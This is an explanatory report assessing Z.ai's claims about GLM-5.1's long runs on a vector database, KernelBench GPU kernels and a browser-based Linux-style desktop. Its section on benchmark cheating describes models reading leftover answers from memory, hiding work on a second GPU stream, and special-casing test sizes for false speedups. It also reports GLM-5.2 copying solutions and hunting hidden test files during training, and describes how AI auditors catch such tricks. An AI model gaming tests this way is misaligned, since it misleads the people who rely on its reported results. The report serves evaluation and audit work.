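At 95% recall, GLM-5.1's database was 2.8 times as fast as bledden's estimated speed, but accounting for the number of threads could easily reverse that order. ANN-Benchmarks runs each search on a single thread, and bledden did the same on a rented Amazon server with 64 virtual processors, leaving most of the machine idle. GLM-5.1's program answered many queries at once, each on its own thread. If bledden's index scaled perfectly, three threads would take it to 23,100 QPS, which is faster than GLM-5.1's database. If GLM-5.1's database ran on 16 threads, each handled about 1,340 QPS, roughly a sixth of bledden's single-thread speed. Real programs rarely scale perfectly, because threads compete for memory and cache, but the uncertainty about threading is much larger than the gap between the two results.

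The web interface has the opposite effect. Programs in the challenge receive queries over HTTP, the protocol browsers use, so for every search they must also read a request, decode 128 numbers and send a reply, while ANN-Benchmarks measures only the search. A commenter in the forum discussion *Am I missing anything?* found that another vector database benchmark mostly measured delays in the client, the program that sends the queries. The commenter could get 50,000 searches per second from the database Redis with its own test tool, but far fewer with a quickly written client, because packing large vectors into messages took so long.

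Such fixed overhead also makes any improvement in the search look smaller. Suppose a query needs 200 microseconds of searching and 100 of request handling. Doubling the speed of the search cuts the total from 300 microseconds to 200, which makes the whole query only 1.5 times as fast. GLM-5.1's search may therefore have improved by more than a factor of 6.9, unless the model also made the request handling faster.

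On a shared cloud server, bledden saw speeds vary by about 12%, enough to make some useful changes look harmful, and so moved to the more consistent Amazon machine. If Z.ai's machine was similarly noisy, a single measurement could not have confirmed GLM-5.1's last two labelled steps, with gains of 10% and 6%. The best of several hundred noisy measurements also tends to be a little too high, because luck affects which version scores highest. Noise of this size is too small to explain a sixfold difference, but it matters for the 14% gap between GLM-5.1's first version and Opus 4.6's best.

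### One run on one old dataset

The run is good evidence that GLM-5.1 can keep improving a program for a long time when a benchmark scores each attempt, but one run can't show how often it succeeds. Language models choose their output partly at random, so a second run could find the clustered design much earlier, much later or not at all. Several runs from the same skeleton would show how typical the 21,472 result was.

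It is also unclear how fast the finished program would be on other data. The MariaDB Foundation's *Big Vector Search Benchmark* (2026), which compares ten databases, leaves out older image collections of this kind because their results would mislead people who search vectors from language models. In bledden's tests, at about 95% recall on the same server, the index reached about 7,700 QPS on SIFT-1M but only 252 on GloVe, a collection of 1.2 million word vectors. The GloVe vectors are longer, with 200 numbers instead of 128, but that explains only a small part of the thirtyfold drop. The search also had to keep 800 candidates to reach that recall, while 50 were more than enough on SIFT-1M. GLM-5.1's database would probably have to search many more clusters on a collection like GloVe too.

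The published labels on GLM-5.1's chart all concern search speed on vectors that stay the same, but real databases do more than search a fixed collection. Zilliz's newer tests measure how much speed falls when a query also filters by price or category, how recall changes while new entries arrive, and how long the first query takes after an idle period. New entries could be a particular problem for GLM-5.1's clustered design, because the cluster centres fit the vectors present when the program built the index and fit less well as the collection changes.

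In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the software engineer Dan Luu argues more generally that people have always sped up programs in ways that help only on a benchmark. Doing this across a large benchmark suite used to take a lot of work, he says, but now a language model in a loop can do it. GLM-5.1 worked in such a loop, with only one dataset to optimize for. Nothing suggests that the model cheated, and its techniques are useful in real databases. Its settings may not work as well on other data, since it chose them by their results on SIFT-1M. Anyone with the final source code could test this in an afternoon by running the program on GloVe, first with the same settings and then with new ones.

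## The GPU kernel run: a 3.6-fold speedup across 50 problems

The GPU run is the best evidence for Z.ai's claim that earlier models stall sooner, because four models had the same task and budget. GLM-5.1's 3.6-fold average speedup calls for more caution, because the baseline was slow and models have often cheated on the underlying benchmark.

### What a GPU kernel does

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. A kernel is a program that runs on these units, usually to perform one operation on a large block of numbers, such as multiplying two matrices. Most machine-learning programmers write Python code with PyTorch, which launches a ready-made kernel for each operation, so they never write one themselves.

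The numbers sit in the GPU's main memory, which is large but slow to reach. The GPU also has small amounts of much faster memory close to its arithmetic units: registers, which hold the values a thread is working on, and shared memory, which a group of threads can use together. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the H100, the NVIDIA chip in Z.ai's run, can move about 3.35 terabytes per second to or from main memory and perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The chip could do almost 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so a kernel that does only a few operations on each number spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

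Programmers can reduce the waiting in two main ways. They can fuse several operations into one kernel, so intermediate results stay in registers, or load a block of numbers into shared memory once and use it many times before fetching the next.

An example shows what fusion saves. Suppose a program multiplies each of 100 million numbers by 3, adds 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. At four bytes each, the numbers take up 400 megabytes. PyTorch would normally launch three kernels, and each would read all 400 megabytes and write them back.

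| Kernel | Megabytes read | Megabytes written |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 3 | 400 | 400 |
| Add 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Replace negatives | 400 | 400 |
| Total for three kernels | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| One fused kernel | 400 | 400 |

The separate kernels move 2,400 megabytes, which takes an H100 at least 0.72 milliseconds. The fused kernel does the same arithmetic but moves only 800 megabytes in 0.24 milliseconds, so it is three times as fast.

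*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. The PyTorch code for GELU, a function that many neural networks apply to every value, launched seven kernels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced them with a single kernel that ran 8.5 times as fast and needed about half the memory.

Fusion helps much less when arithmetic takes most of the time. The Stanford lab calculates that when an H100 multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, but moving data to and from memory takes only 0.029. A second kernel that replaced the negative results with zero would add about 0.02 milliseconds, so fusing the two would make the pair only about 14% faster.

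### KernelBench Level 3

Z.ai took its problems from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 PyTorch programs. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete model architectures, most of them taken from popular code repositories. These architectures include the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG, and MiniGPT, a small language model.

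Each problem consists of a PyTorch class called Model and the functions that generate its inputs, so the size and number format of the data are known in advance. The language model must write a class called ModelNew that produces the same outputs in less time, using any technique and any programming language. In Level 3 it must also decide which parts are worth rewriting, since only some of the many operations in a full architecture take much time.

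The benchmark runs both classes on five random inputs, compares their outputs and times each class over repeated trials. It has no reference solutions, so nobody knows how fast the best possible program for each problem would be.

Early results were poor. When Ouyang and colleagues gave each model a single attempt at the Level 3 problems, OpenAI's o1 did best, beating PyTorch on 12% of them, while GPT-4o never beat PyTorch. Letting a model revise its work with feedback from the compiler and the timer raised the share only to 18%. GLM-5.1's 3.6-fold average speedup across the whole level 14 months later was a large improvement, though it came from a far bigger budget.

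### Z.ai's set-up

Each problem's container had one H100 GPU. VentureBeat reports that Z.ai ran the original and the new program in separate CUDA contexts. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, and a context is roughly a program's private workspace on the chip. Separate contexts make it harder for the new program to reuse results that the original left in memory.

Lushbinary's *GLM-5.1 for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026) gives the test for matching outputs. A new value could differ from the original by at most

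0.0001 + 0.0001 × |original value|

so an original value of 2 allowed an error of 0.0003. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round after each addition, and a parallel program that adds the same numbers in a different order gets a slightly different sum.

According to *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, GLM-5.1 worked for more than 24 hours without interruption. Z.ai probably ran the 50 problems in parallel. If each problem used its limit of 1,200 turns, running them one after another in 24 hours would leave 1.4 seconds per turn, too little to write and compile a kernel. Running them all at once would leave 72 seconds per turn, which is much more plausible.

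### Four models with the same budget

Z.ai plotted average speedup against the number of turns for four models. The final figures below come from The Decoder, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Average speedup | Shape of the curve | Relative to GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2× | Still rising at the end | 1.62 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.6× | Still rising after 1,000 turns | 1.38 |
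| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8× | Rose for longer than GLM-5, then flattened | 1.08 |
| GLM-5 | 2.6× | Rose quickly, then flattened early | 1.00 |

In the Conffab talk, Li gave a figure of about 800 turns for both GLM-5 and Opus 4.5, but the written accounts separate the two. Novita AI, which hosts GLM-5.1 for customers, says GLM-5 levelled off first, while Opus 4.5 kept improving for a while before it tapered off. GLM-5 may therefore have made most of its gains well before turn 800.

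All four models improved more slowly over time, but the two best were still improving when they reached the 1,200-turn limit, so the chart doesn't show where they would have stopped. That limit is long enough to separate GLM-5.1 from GLM-5, but it may be too short to show the full difference between GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6.

The comparison covers 50 problems but shows only one curve per model. The small gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 could easily change if Z.ai repeated the test. GLM-5.1's lead over GLM-5 is large enough that it would probably remain.

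### What the average hides

All four figures are geometric means, which are less affected by a few large speedups than ordinary averages are. For speedups of 1, 2 and 18, the ordinary average is 7, although two of the three programs are at most twice as fast as before. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 18, or about 3.3. It also treats gains and losses evenly. If one program becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the geometric mean is 1, while the ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests an overall speedup.

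The result is a geometric mean over 50 problems, so no single success can change it much. Doubling the speed of one program raises the mean by a factor of 2^(1/50), or 1.4%. To get from GLM-5's 2.6 to 3.6 this way, GLM-5.1 would have needed programs twice as fast as GLM-5's on about half the problems and equally fast on the rest.

The geometric mean doesn't show how evenly GLM-5.1's gains were spread. A mean of about 3.6 could come from all 50 programs running 3.6 times as fast, or from ten running 50 times as fast and the other forty only about 1.9 times. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the model would do for their own program. Lushbinary reports that Z.ai capped the speedup on each problem at 50 times. The cap limits the effect of outliers but doesn't remove it, because a single problem at 50 still raises the mean by 8% compared with no gain on that problem.

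### A slow baseline

The 3.6-fold speedup of GLM-5.1's programs is relative to PyTorch's default eager mode, which launches a kernel for each operation as it reaches that operation, without looking for later ones to fuse with it. Eager mode is convenient for development, but people who care about speed often use PyTorch's built-in compiler, torch.compile. The compiler analyzes the whole program and generates fused kernels. Its strongest setting, max-autotune, also tries several versions of important kernels and keeps the fastest.

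Z.ai also reported that compiled code ran on average 1.15 times as fast as eager mode with default settings and 1.49 times as fast with max-autotune. For a program that takes 10 milliseconds in eager mode, the averages would give the following times.

| Version | Speedup over eager mode | Time (milliseconds) | GLM-5.1's gain over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager PyTorch | 1.00× | 10.0 | 3.6× |
| torch.compile, default | 1.15× | 8.7 | 3.1× |
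| torch.compile, max-autotune | 1.49× | 6.7 | 2.4× |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.6× | 2.8 | – |

The last column assumes that Z.ai measured the compiler on the same 50 problems. If so, 2.4 is the geometric mean of GLM-5.1's speedups over the compiler, because dividing two geometric means gives the geometric mean of the individual ratios. This figure is more useful for anyone who already uses the compiler. The gain is still large, but the compiler needs one line of code and usually a few minutes, whereas GLM-5.1 had up to 1,200 turns per problem.

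The comparison between models is more reliable than the 3.6-fold speedup because the baseline time cancels out. The speedup on a problem is the baseline time divided by the new time, so dividing GLM-5.1's speedup by GLM-5's leaves only the running times of their two programs. Apart from the effect of the cap, a slow baseline inflates every model's figure by the same factor and doesn't change GLM-5.1's 38% lead over GLM-5.

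Even eager mode can run faster than it does in many tests. Recent NVIDIA chips have units called Tensor Cores for matrix multiplication. PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers in a mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs slightly, but the user has to switch it on. Zhang and colleagues argue that a realistic baseline should have TF32 on, since otherwise a model can get a large speedup just by enabling it. When they turned it on in the baseline and tested the outputs more strictly, GPT-5.5's average speedup over all three levels of KernelBench dropped from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

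Level 3 is less affected by this problem than those totals suggest. Switching on TF32 cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on only six of the 50 problems. If the baseline became twice as fast on six problems and stayed the same on the others, a mean speedup of 3.6 would drop to 3.3. The real effect could be larger, because smaller changes on other problems would add to it. VentureBeat and Lushbinary describe Z.ai's baseline as eager PyTorch but do not mention TF32.

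Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction penalizes programs that leave matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's own library, which is often the sensible choice. Their 0.88 may therefore be somewhat too harsh.

### The techniques

Z.ai's column lists the main techniques GLM-5.1 used as custom kernels in CUDA and Triton, fused matrix operations, shared-memory tiling and CUDA Graphs. It does not give the contribution of each.

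Programmers usually write CUDA kernels in a form of C++, which lets them control individual threads and the memory those threads use. Triton is a simpler language, based on Python, in which the programmer describes what happens to a block of numbers and a compiler arranges the threads. PyTorch's compiler also generates Triton code, so a model writing in Triton has to find a fusion or a rearrangement that the PyTorch compiler's rules don't cover in order to beat it.

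A custom kernel can run faster because it can be written for a single input size. In a Level 2 example from Zhang and colleagues, the data had 64 channels, and GPT-5.5 wrote that number into a loop. The compiler could then write out all 64 steps in advance and keep the intermediate values in registers, and the program ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues consider this legitimate because human experts do it too, but the kernel would give wrong answers for data with more channels. Some of GLM-5.1's 3.6-fold speedup may also depend on fixed input sizes.

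The fused matrix operations used cuBLASLt, an NVIDIA library for matrix multiplication. A neural network layer typically multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to each column and applies a simple function to every value. The library can do the last two steps, called the epilogue, before it writes the result to main memory. GLM-5.1 could therefore reduce memory traffic without writing its own matrix multiplication code, which is very hard to do as well as NVIDIA does.

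Tiling is the standard way to reuse data in fast memory. To compute one number in the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a kernel needs a row of 4,096 numbers from one matrix and a column of 4,096 from the other. If it fetched them from main memory for each of the 16.8 million results, it would read about 275 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, which takes an H100 82 milliseconds. With tiling, a group of threads computes a 64 × 64 square of results. It loads a small tile of each matrix into shared memory and uses every number 64 times. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 64, to 4.3 gigabytes, which takes 1.3 milliseconds. Larger tiles and the chip's caches reduce the traffic further.

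CUDA Graphs instead reduce the time spent launching kernels. Each time PyTorch launches a kernel, the CPU has to prepare the launch, which takes several microseconds. If a network launches 300 kernels at 5 microseconds each, preparation takes 1.5 milliseconds. If the GPU needs only 0.5 milliseconds to run them, it is idle most of the time. A CUDA Graph records the sequence once and replays it with a single launch, so the total could approach 0.5 milliseconds, three times as fast, without changing any kernel.

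Such gains depend heavily on the size of the problem. The Stanford lab found that dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 problems in the original benchmark ran so briefly on an H100 that launch overhead could make up most of the measured time, so it enlarged them in version 0.1. It doesn't say that it enlarged the Level 3 problems as a group, so a model may still speed up some of them mainly by removing launch overhead. A company that runs large models on big batches of data would gain less from doing this. Max-autotune also uses CUDA Graphs by default, so the 2.4 is a better guide than the 3.6 to what GLM-5.1 added beyond this technique.

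### Other KernelBench results

Other tests of Level 3 have produced much lower speedups. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave seven leading models five independent attempts at each problem, without feedback, and counted the fastest correct program. On Level 3, average speedups ranged from 0.59 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.92 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.80 and Opus 4.8 got 0.63, although both are newer than Opus 4.6, which reached 4.2 in Z.ai's test.

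Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter baseline and a different chip, the H200, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The main reason is probably feedback. Their models had to write a fast kernel without ever running it, while Z.ai's could compile, measure and rewrite for hundreds of turns. This supports Z.ai's general point that long runs are useful for such work. It also means that readers can learn little about a model from its KernelBench speedup without knowing how many turns it had.

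A result from March 2026 lies between the two. Wizwand's web leaderboard *Kernel Generation on KernelBench Level 3 (Hard)* lists Claude Opus 4.6 in Kernel-Smith, a system that improves kernels by evolutionary search. Opus 4.6 wrote correct programs for 98% of the problems and beat the baseline on 62%. It averaged 2.02 on AMSR, which appears to be a speedup ratio. That is about half its score in Z.ai's run, though the averages may not be directly comparable. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.61 in Kernel-Smith.

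These results show that the harness, the budget and the baseline can change a model's score by more than the difference between GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. They neither confirm nor contradict the 3.6-fold speedup, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a GLM model and Kernel-Smith's search differs from Z.ai's loop.

### How models cheat on kernel benchmarks

A kernel benchmark checks two things, the output and the running time, and a program can sometimes pass both checks without doing the work. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, whose members created KernelBench, lists several tricks that models have used:

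- The new program does nothing, and the test reads the correct answer from memory that the original program had just used.
- The program does its work on a second stream, which is a separate queue of GPU tasks, while the timer measures only the first.
- The model writes a CUDA kernel but never calls it, and uses PyTorch's own operations instead.

The first two produce false speedups. The third usually gives correct results and an accurate speed measurement, but the model has avoided the task of writing a kernel.

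Other programs exploit the test data. The most extreme case that Zhang and colleagues found involved ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input untouched if it had the exact dimensions of the test, 4,096 × 393,216, and ran a ReLU kernel for any other size. The program passed the standard test with a reported speedup of 374 times, but failed when the researchers reversed the signs of the inputs.

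The lab recommends comparing each result with the limits of the hardware, which could have caught this one. The ReLU input takes up about 6.4 gigabytes, so a real kernel has to move almost 13 gigabytes in and out of memory. That takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200, which moves 4.8 terabytes per second. A 374-fold speedup implies a time of around a hundredth of a millisecond. The check is less useful when a program skips only part of the work, because its time may still be physically possible.

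Three Level 2 problems are flawed because later steps cancel out earlier ones, so the output is zero for any input. GPT-5.5's programs took advantage of this by returning zeros, for 71-fold, 34-fold and 235-fold speedups. The answers were mathematically correct, so Zhang and colleagues removed the problems instead of marking the programs as wrong.

Tricks based on input values seem to be less common in Level 3. The stricter tests caught at least one model on 26 of the 100 Level 1 problems but only two of the 50 in Level 3. A full network has no single step that a program can skip the way it can skip ReLU. Level 3 has a different weakness. Its networks are untrained and have random weights, and in some deep ones the signal fades until the output is almost the same for every standard input. A program that ignored its input and returned a stored answer might pass.

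When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used KernelBench, it removed 43 problems from the three levels, partly because some had outputs that were too small or barely varied. The Stanford lab later repaired many problems. The recurrent networks in Level 3 had kept information from one call to the next, so their output could depend on earlier calls, and the lab changed them to fix this. If Z.ai used the original problems, some of its 50 may have had these faults.

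### Who audited the results

Z.ai checked for cheating. VentureBeat reports that all solutions were "independently audited for benchmark exploitation", and Lushbinary identifies the auditors as two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both running at very high effort settings.

The auditors checked that each program:

1. did not exploit the behaviour of the benchmark
2. worked on arbitrary new inputs
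3. kept all its computation on the default CUDA stream.

The second check is meant to catch programs like the ReLU shortcut, and the third rules out hiding work from the timer by running it on another stream. If the audits led to different speedups for a program, Z.ai used the lower one. This cautious rule and the cap suggest that Z.ai seriously tried to remove false results.

The audit was independent in that neither model came from Z.ai or had written GLM-5.1's programs, but Z.ai ran the audit and reported its outcome. Opus 4.6, which finished first among the four models compared, also audited its own programs. GPT-5.4 was not in the comparison and provided a second check, but a model may be less likely to notice a trick it would use itself.

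To test how well this kind of audit works, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read 453 kernels that had passed the stricter tests and still ran faster than PyTorch.

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both models objected | 6 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.5 objected | 34 |
| Neither objected | 405 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude both objected to only six of the 48 kernels that at least one of them flagged. The researchers reviewed those six by hand and judged two to be legitimate. Most of GPT-5.5's additional objections concerned unusual inputs, such as values that are not valid numbers. The eight kernels that only Claude flagged had more serious problems, because they used incorrect algebra that happened to give results within the tolerance. An audit that rejected a kernel only when both models objected would have missed them. Z.ai's rule of taking the lower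 speedup is safer, provided that one auditor's objection was enough to lower the score.

Some of the explanations were also wrong. One of the four kernels that the researchers counted as cheating computes running products and stops once a product reaches exactly zero, leaving the remaining results at zero. Claude wrongly objected that this would fail for inputs of 1 or more. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the shortcut is correct for all finite inputs. GPT-5.5 correctly explained that the kernel mishandles infinite or invalid values that come after the zero. An AI audit can find suspicious code quickly, but someone still has to check its reasoning. Lushbinary's description of Z.ai's audit does not mention a human review.

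### Cheating during GLM-5.2's training

Z.ai later found that its next model, GLM-5.2, tried to cheat on coding tasks during training more often than its predecessor had, The Decoder reported. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward if its answer passes the tests. GLM-5.2 sometimes downloaded the solution from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also searched the file system for hidden test files, and in some cases fed what it found into a script that produced the answer.

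Z.ai responded with a two-stage filter. Fixed rules first pick out suspicious actions, and a language model then assesses the intent behind them. The system blocks any action the model flags as cheating and returns a dummy result, but lets the attempt continue because stopping it could make training unstable.

The report on GLM-5.2 suggests that the earlier model, presumably GLM-5.1, made some attempts to cheat in training, since Z.ai said GLM-5.2 made more, but it is not evidence that GLM-5.1 cheated in the GPU run. KernelBench offers fewer chances to copy an answer because it comes without reference solutions. A model with the same habit would gain more by manipulating the timer or exploiting the test inputs, so the reliability of the result depends on how well the two AI auditors caught such attempts.

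## The desktop run: eight hours without a score to optimize

In the desktop run, GLM-5.1 had no score to raise, so it had to judge for itself what would improve the desktop. Z.ai's evidence for the result consists of descriptions, a video and a slide. Z.ai has also given conflicting accounts of what the model received at the start.

### One prompt and a review loop

GLM-5.1's task was to build a Linux-style desktop environment that runs in a web browser. According to Novita AI, whose account follows Z.ai's launch post, the model received a single prompt, with no design mockups and no feedback along the way.

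The harness ran a simple loop:

1. The model works on the desktop until it considers the round finished.
2. The harness has the model review its own output for missing features, rough styling and broken interactions.
3. The model chooses what to add or repair, and the next round starts.

Suppose the desktop has a file browser and a text editor, but the editor can't save. In one review the model notices this and adds a save button. In the next it finds that a saved file doesn't appear in the file browser until the user reopens the window, so it makes the file browser update after each save. Much of the work of building a desktop is like this, because each new application has to fit in with the existing ones.

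According to Lushbinary's *GLM-5.1 Built a Full Linux Desktop in 8 Hours* (2026), the model first produced a basic layout with a taskbar and a simple window. It then added a file browser, a terminal, a text editor and windows that a user could drag, resize and minimize. Late in the run, it added a system monitor, a calculator and games, and made the styling more consistent.

It is unclear how GLM-5.1 reviewed the styling. The model accepts only text, so it could not look at a screenshot. It could read its own code, run tests, or get the position and size of each element from the browser. The harness could also have sent screenshots to a second model that describes images in words, but Z.ai doesn't mention one. The method matters because overlapping icons are much easier to notice in a picture than in code.

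### Three accounts of the same run

Z.ai has described the run in its launch post, in its official column and in Zixuan Li's talk.

| | Launch post | Official column | Li's talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One prompt, no starter code or mockups | An architecture blueprint | A prompt asking for 50 or more working apps |
| Time | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours of "cumulative coding time" |
| Steps | – | More than 1,200 | – |
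| First useful result | – | After 20 minutes | – |
| Output | File browser, terminal, text editor, system monitor, calculator, games | Window manager, status bar, VPN manager, Chinese fonts, game library, a 4.8 MB file | More than 50 apps |

The blueprint is the hardest detail to reconcile with the others. *GLM-5.1 Open Source* describes someone drawing it during the day, handing it to GLM-5.1 before going to bed and finding a complete system in the morning. The blueprint may have been the single prompt, or part of it. Z.ai may also have run the task more than once, or the column may have embellished the story a little.

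Novita AI writes that the model decided the whole roadmap itself. If a person had already chosen the main components and how they fit together, GLM-5.1 did less of the planning than Novita AI suggests. Li would probably not think such a blueprint helped much, since he considers it a common misconception that a thorough plan makes a model capable of long tasks.

The prompt on Li's slide at the Conffab talk was "Build a web-based Linux replica with 50+ fully functional apps." He added that it did not matter which 50. A number like this helps a great deal, because a model asked only for a Linux-style desktop could reasonably treat the task as finished after building six apps.

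The column's figures of 1,200 steps in eight hours work out to an average of 24 seconds per step. If there were 50 apps, each got roughly 24 steps and ten minutes on average at most, since the model also had to work on the windows, the taskbar and repairs. That is enough time for a calculator or a simple game, so most of the apps were probably small. At the same pace, the first useful result came after about 50 steps.

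Lou, a leader at Z.ai, gave a higher number in a post quoted by VentureBeat, writing that agents could manage about 20 steps at the end of 2025 and that GLM-5.1 could manage 1,700. Lou was describing the model in general, so the 1,700 shouldn't replace the column's figure for this run.

The 4.8 MB is harder to interpret because the file probably includes material that GLM-5.1 did not write, such as images, code libraries or fonts. A Chinese font alone can take up several megabytes because it contains thousands of characters. If the file were all the model's own code, it would come to 1.2 million tokens at about four characters per token, and the model would have had to write 42 tokens of finished code per second for eight hours, with no time for reasoning, testing or rewriting.

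Z.ai also says the result equals a week's work for a team of four developers. With 40-hour weeks, that is 160 hours of labour, or 20 times the length of the run. The column gives no basis for the estimate, which would depend on how many of the apps the developers had to build and whether they had to test them properly and write maintainable code.

### What a browser desktop contains

The kernel, the core of an operating system, divides the processor and memory among programs, controls the hardware, stores files and prevents programs from interfering with one another. A desktop environment such as GNOME runs on top of the kernel and provides the windows, panels and basic applications. GLM-5.1 imitated only the desktop environment, and the user's real operating system still did the kernel's work.

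A web desktop usually does less than it appears to, because the browser stops web pages from controlling the computer they run on. The table compares a real Linux desktop with a typical web desktop that has no server.

| Part | Linux desktop | Typical web imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Belong to separate programs | Are movable boxes on one web page |
| Files | Are on the computer's disk | Exist in a virtual file tree inside the browser |
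| Terminal | Runs any installed program | Responds to a set of commands written for the page |
| System monitor | Gets its data from the kernel | Reports on the page itself or shows made-up numbers |
| VPN manager | Changes the computer's network connection | Shows settings that have no effect outside the page |
| Web browser | Has its own engine for displaying pages | Displays pages with the browser the user already has open |

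The VPN manager in Z.ai's column is the clearest case. A VPN sends a computer's internet traffic through another machine, and an ordinary web page can't set one up. The VPN manager was therefore only a settings screen, unless GLM-5.1 also wrote a server program. Such a program could make the terminal and even the VPN work, but Z.ai doesn't say that GLM-5.1 wrote one.

*Web-OS Tarnished Edition*, a small project by Kyoske2, shows how much of a desktop one person can imitate. It has nine apps and is written in plain web code. The file manager shows a small virtual file tree, and the browser loads real websites in an iframe, an element that displays one web page inside another. Some sites refuse to load this way, so Kyoske2 added a fallback.

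*30 Days of Vibe Coding* describes a larger desktop, which it calls "a fake one in the browser." The author made it by prompting an AI model, as the last of 30 daily projects. It has a login screen, several workspaces and a terminal, and it can launch the other 29 projects as apps. The prompt listed most of the features, down to the screensaver. If GLM-5.1 worked without a detailed blueprint, it had to think of many such features itself. But if a desktop like this can be made in a day, the taskbar and windows are weak evidence of a model's ability, and the depth of the apps matters much more.

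Leiter's *Sandcastle* describes a web-based Linux desktop for running existing applications on a tablet, whereas GLM-5.1 had to write its own versions of such programs. Leiter explains the idea through X11, the protocol that many Linux machines use to display windows. It lets an application run on one machine while another draws its windows and sends back the user's clicks and key presses. Like GLM-5.1's desktop, Leiter's was built without any handwritten code.

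In the *GLM-5.1* thread on Hacker News, gavinray called the "8 hour Linux Desktop" a bit disingenuous because, according to the fine print, it was a browser page. That fine print was Z.ai's own task description, "build a Linux-style desktop environment as a web application", which is accurate and shows that Z.ai didn't hide what the model had built. The column's description of the result as "a fully functional Linux desktop system" is harder to defend, as is the heading "Replicate an OS" on the slide in Li's talk.

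gavinray also suspected that the browser and many of the other apps were iframes. For the browser this is very likely, since writing a browser engine is an enormous job and a web page already runs inside one. For the other apps it would matter what the iframes contained. A game that GLM-5.1 wrote as a separate page and loaded in an iframe is still its own work, and separating apps like this is good practice because a crash in one is less likely to affect the rest. A game from somebody else's website would not count.

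### Whether other models stop early

Z.ai presents the desktop as something other models fail to build. In The Decoder's version of the claim, most models produce a taskbar and a few placeholder windows, then stop. VentureBeat attributes this to "previous models". Neither account names a model or describes a test.

Lushbinary says more specifically that most models, including earlier versions of GLM, give up quickly "in a single run" and have no mechanism for reviewing their work to find what is missing. This suggests that the other models worked without the review loop. If so, Z.ai changed both the model and the harness between the two results it describes.

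| | Single run | Eight hours with the review loop |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | No published result | Desktop with working apps |
| Other models | Taskbar and placeholder windows | No published result |

The difference between the two known results could come from the model, the loop or both. Testing the missing combinations of model and loop would separate these effects. If GLM-5.1 also stopped at a taskbar in a single run, the loop would explain much of the difference. If GLM-5 built a similar desktop inside the loop, GLM-5.1 would have little advantage.

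GLM-5.1's early output suggests that the loop mattered. Its desktop started as a taskbar and a simple window, which Lushbinary compares to the result of a short session. Early in its run, then, GLM-5.1 had got about as far as the other models had when they stopped. Lushbinary also claims that only GLM-5.1 stays productive for the full eight hours, but it gives no result for any other model in the loop.

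Li said in the talk that Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 might achieve the goal, while smaller models or ones that people run on their own computers sometimes could not. Those two models are newer than GLM-5.1, so his remark doesn't contradict a claim about earlier models, but it makes that claim less important for anyone choosing a model today.

### The harness's part and the model's part

As in the vector database run, the harness kept the work going, this time by prompting the model for another review whenever it reported that it had finished. The run's length is therefore not evidence that GLM-5.1 was persistent.

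A harness can also make up for some weaknesses in the work itself. Li recommended three measures to people whose models struggle with long tasks:

- If the model drifts from its goal, have it use a checklist and reread the goal every few steps.
- If errors accumulate, force it to verify its work after each meaningful step.
- If it gets stuck, have it decide whether to continue, revise or abandon its plan.

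The review step in the desktop run resembles the second and third of these measures. Z.ai has not published the instructions the model received in each review. They could have ranged from "look for improvements," which would leave the model to decide nearly everything, to a checklist of 30 things a good desktop needs, which would make many of those decisions for it.

However, the loop can't make the late rounds useful. A weaker model might keep changing colours, add duplicate apps or break the file browser while repairing the terminal. As the program grows, each change can affect more existing code, and a smaller share of that code fits in the model's context window. If the published list of apps is accurate and they all worked together at the end, GLM-5.1 managed this reasonably well, which is the best argument that the model contributed something the harness could not.

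GLM-5.1 also wrote some regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken existing features, and its code passed them. But a model tends to test only what it has thought of. If it forgot that a user might close the editor with unsaved text, it would probably forget to test that too. Z.ai says that no person tested the desktop or reviewed the code during the run.

### How to grade a desktop

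An evaluator can turn parts of the request into checks. Li said that Z.ai does this with vision models and computer-use agents, which look at the screen and operate programs with clicks and key presses. The agents click into every app to check whether the result meets the full requirements.

A check of the text editor might go like this:

1. Open the editor and type a sentence.
2. Save the file and close the editor.
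3. Find the file in the file browser.
4. Open it again and confirm that the sentence is there.

A placeholder window would fail at the first step, and an editor with a save button that does nothing would fail at the third. The method works well for checking completeness, but the result depends on how strict the checks are. An agent that only opens each app and looks for an error message would accept an empty window.

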